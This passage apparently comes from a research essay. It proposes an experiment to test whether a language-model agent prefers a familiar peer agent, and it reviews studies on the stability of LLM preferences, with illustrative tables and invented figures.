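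To estimate lapses, the experimenter needs some choices in which one option is clearly bad. With the invented numbers above, the agent should almost never pay 40 extra credits for D. If it does so 5 per cent of the time, it is probably choosing at random in about 10 per cent of trials. Repeating identical choices also helps. Abels and colleagues ran 100 of their 500 scenarios in each game ten times to see how much the answers varied.

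Even a good fit leaves some ambiguity. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. They also used a single wording for each game, and scripted partners whose rules the models knew. With real peers, an agent might choose D because it wrongly believes that D is more accurate. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) handles a similar problem by asking the model for its beliefs as well as observing its choices, to tell whether bad choices come from wrong beliefs or unwanted preferences. An experimenter could likewise ask the agent how accurate it expects D and E to be, and add the difference between the two estimates to the equation.

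### How stable are language models' preferences?

An agent's preference for a peer is unlikely to be more stable than its other preferences, and findings from 2025 and 2026 suggest that those depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general with its decisions in specific scenarios.

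Some of the best evidence for stable preferences comes from Wang and colleagues, because their models had to work on the tasks they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and were less likely to have circular ones, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Models also tended to agree about which kinds of question they would rather answer. But several models strongly favoured an option because of its position. When the researchers excluded those models, they could no longer detect a link between capability and consistency for occupational tasks.

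*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tests 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards. Changing the option labels from a and b to x and y had little effect on most models' choices at some time horizons but more at others. Reframing the scenario shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely changed others. A result from one model with one prompt is therefore weak evidence about other models or prompts.

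Forcing a choice can also make an agent appear to have a preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract. Every model gave one of these neutral answers in at least 48 per cent of comparisons. Excluding these answers made the stated preferences better predictors of forced choices in detailed dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the value rankings from the two tasks rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few definite choices were left to rank. An agent forced to choose between D and E may likewise pick D consistently but say "either" when it can.

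Preferences measured in one setting may not carry over to another. In the study by Abels and colleagues, three models without special instructions weighted a partner's payoff about equally with their own when answering standard one-off questions, but gave it almost no weight in games where their interests conflicted with the partner's. Estimates from one game did help to predict choices in another, so the models' behaviour in games was not arbitrary, but their answers to the one-off questions predicted it poorly.

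Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found a similar gap between choice and effort. They inferred seven models' preferences from choices between pairs of outcomes, and these preferences predicted 94 per cent of further choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund either a preferred or a dispreferred outcome if the text won a competition. Judges chose the text written for the preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Direct instructions to try hard produced the better text 76.8 per cent of the time, which shows that the models could do better work when told to.

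An agent might reliably choose D but write no better when D benefits. Male voles showed a similar pattern, huddling selectively but not working harder for familiar animals. Such a result in an agent would be evidence against D's benefit working as an incentive, but the agent's choices would still need an explanation.

These studies all concern tasks, outcomes, money or general values. None tests whether a model prefers one peer to another. Such a preference would depend on the agent's memory as well as its training.

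### A replacement experiment

In a hypothetical experiment, the subject is a help-desk agent whose language model reads the agent's notes and chooses its helpers. Two peers, D and E, have different writing styles. A coin toss decides which of them works with the agent on a style guide for 20 sessions. The agent also reads transcripts of the same length in which the other peer does the same work with a third agent, just as well and as politely.

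The agent therefore sees both names and both styles about equally often, and has equal reason to think well of each peer, but it shares a past with only one. We can call this partner D and the other peer E. If the agent liked D's style from the start, it would also favour D in runs where E was the partner instead, so that liking would average out across many runs.

The agent then chooses a helper to check refunds, a job for which the style guide is irrelevant. It sees an audit of 50 past refunds for each candidate, and each got 40 right. The software takes the helpers' answers from a fixed set, so the choice can't affect how well the job is done. Across trials, the experimenter varies the prices and wording, lists D first half the time, and sometimes lets the agent answer "either". The experimenter repeats the choices in later sessions and with other tasks.

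Next, the experimenter saves the agent's state and runs the following week several times from that point. In the first version, D and E continue unchanged. In the second, a copy of D replaces it, with the same weights, instructions, style and name but without the shared history. E also restarts without its memory, so a general dislike of reset peers would affect both candidates. In the third, a stranger with a different style takes over the name D. In the fourth, D keeps its memory but gets a new name, K.

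The agent has to know about these changes, because it can't respond to a loss it hasn't noticed. Before choosing, it reads a short, accurate notice about each candidate, and every candidate comes with the same kind of audit. The software also retrieves the same notes in every version, even when D has a new name.

A learned script is harder to rule out. An agent may act loyally because the notes read like the beginning of a story about loyal partners, and such stories often include a friend who no longer remembers. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests a way to test for this kind of imitation. The study gave models descriptions of two invented currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana, along with information about people's choices that didn't show which currency they preferred. One example was that people prefer 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits. Anybody would prefer the larger amount,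 so a model that then favoured Tanas would be reacting to the mention of a preference without any evidence that people prefer the currency itself.

In a fifth version of the week, based on the same idea, the experimenter keeps the events the same but rewrites the records so that phrases such as "trusted colleague" describe E, and D's record becomes a plain log. If the agent switches to E, it was responding to the language of loyalty.

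| Explanation for choosing D | D and E unchanged | Copy of D without the history | Stranger named D | D renamed K | Warm wording moved to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Even split | Even split | Even split | Even split | Even split |
| Familiar label | D | Copy | Stranger | Even split | D |
| Preferred type | D | Copy | Even split | K | D |
| Learned script | D | Depends on the notice | Depends on the notice | Depends on the notice | E |
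| Relational preference | D | Even split | Even split | K | D |

The second row assumes the agent has become used to the name attached to its own sessions. The third assumes it came to like D's style while they worked together. "Even split" in the third row also assumes that the agent doesn't happen to prefer the stranger's style to E's.

Real results will probably be mixed, so it is better to compare prices than to look for a perfect match with one row. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the indifference price is 6.9 credits for D, 4.9 for the copy, 1.0 for the stranger and 5.9 for D under its new name. Removing the shared history lowers the price by 2.0 credits. The name alone is worth 1.0, and D's manner accounts for the remaining 3.9.

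This breakdown assumes that the three parts add up without affecting one another. The experimenter can check this by comparing two measures of the name's value, the stranger's price and the fall in price when D is renamed. Here both are 1.0. If they differed a lot, the parts would be affecting one another, and the experimenter could not divide the price this way.

In this example, the agent seemed willing to pay 6.9 credits, mostly because it likes D's manner. Only 2.0 of those credits depend on its shared history with D, so only that part could reflect a relational preference.

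The number of runs matters more than the number of choices, because all the choices in a run depend on the same shared history. If the effect of history varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 credits, the average effect over 64 runs would have a standard error of $4/\sqrt{64} = 0.5$ credits. An average effect of 2.0 credits would then be hard to attribute to chance.

### What would count against a relational preference

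The clearest negative result would be that the agent pays as much for the copy without the shared history as for D. Suppose the two prices differ by 0.2 credits, with an interval from −0.8 to 1.2. If the experimenter had decided beforehand that an effect below 2 credits was too small to matter, this result would count against a relational preference large enough to matter. A much wider interval would leave the question open.

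The agent must also have registered the change. To check this, the experimenter could ask it afterwards which candidate had worked with it on the style guide, or use a conditional probe to test whether its internal states distinguish D from the copy. If the agent can't tell them apart, equal prices show only that the notice failed.

Some results would count against a stable preference before any replacement. If the agent splits its choices evenly between D and E once their records match, usefulness or familiarity probably explained its earlier favouritism. If it says "either" whenever it can and won't give up even one credit to choose D, any preference is too weak to matter much. If D's advantage follows the list order, or moves to E when the warm wording does, it comes from the prompt rather than the peer. If the advantage disappears by the next session, even though the software still retrieves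 the notes about D, the preference isn't stable.

Other results would be poor evidence against a relational preference. The agent may gradually come to favour the copy as they build a new history together. It may accept a full copy that has all of D's memories. It may also choose D at a substantial sacrifice without doing better work when D benefits, as the studies of voles and language models would lead us to expect.
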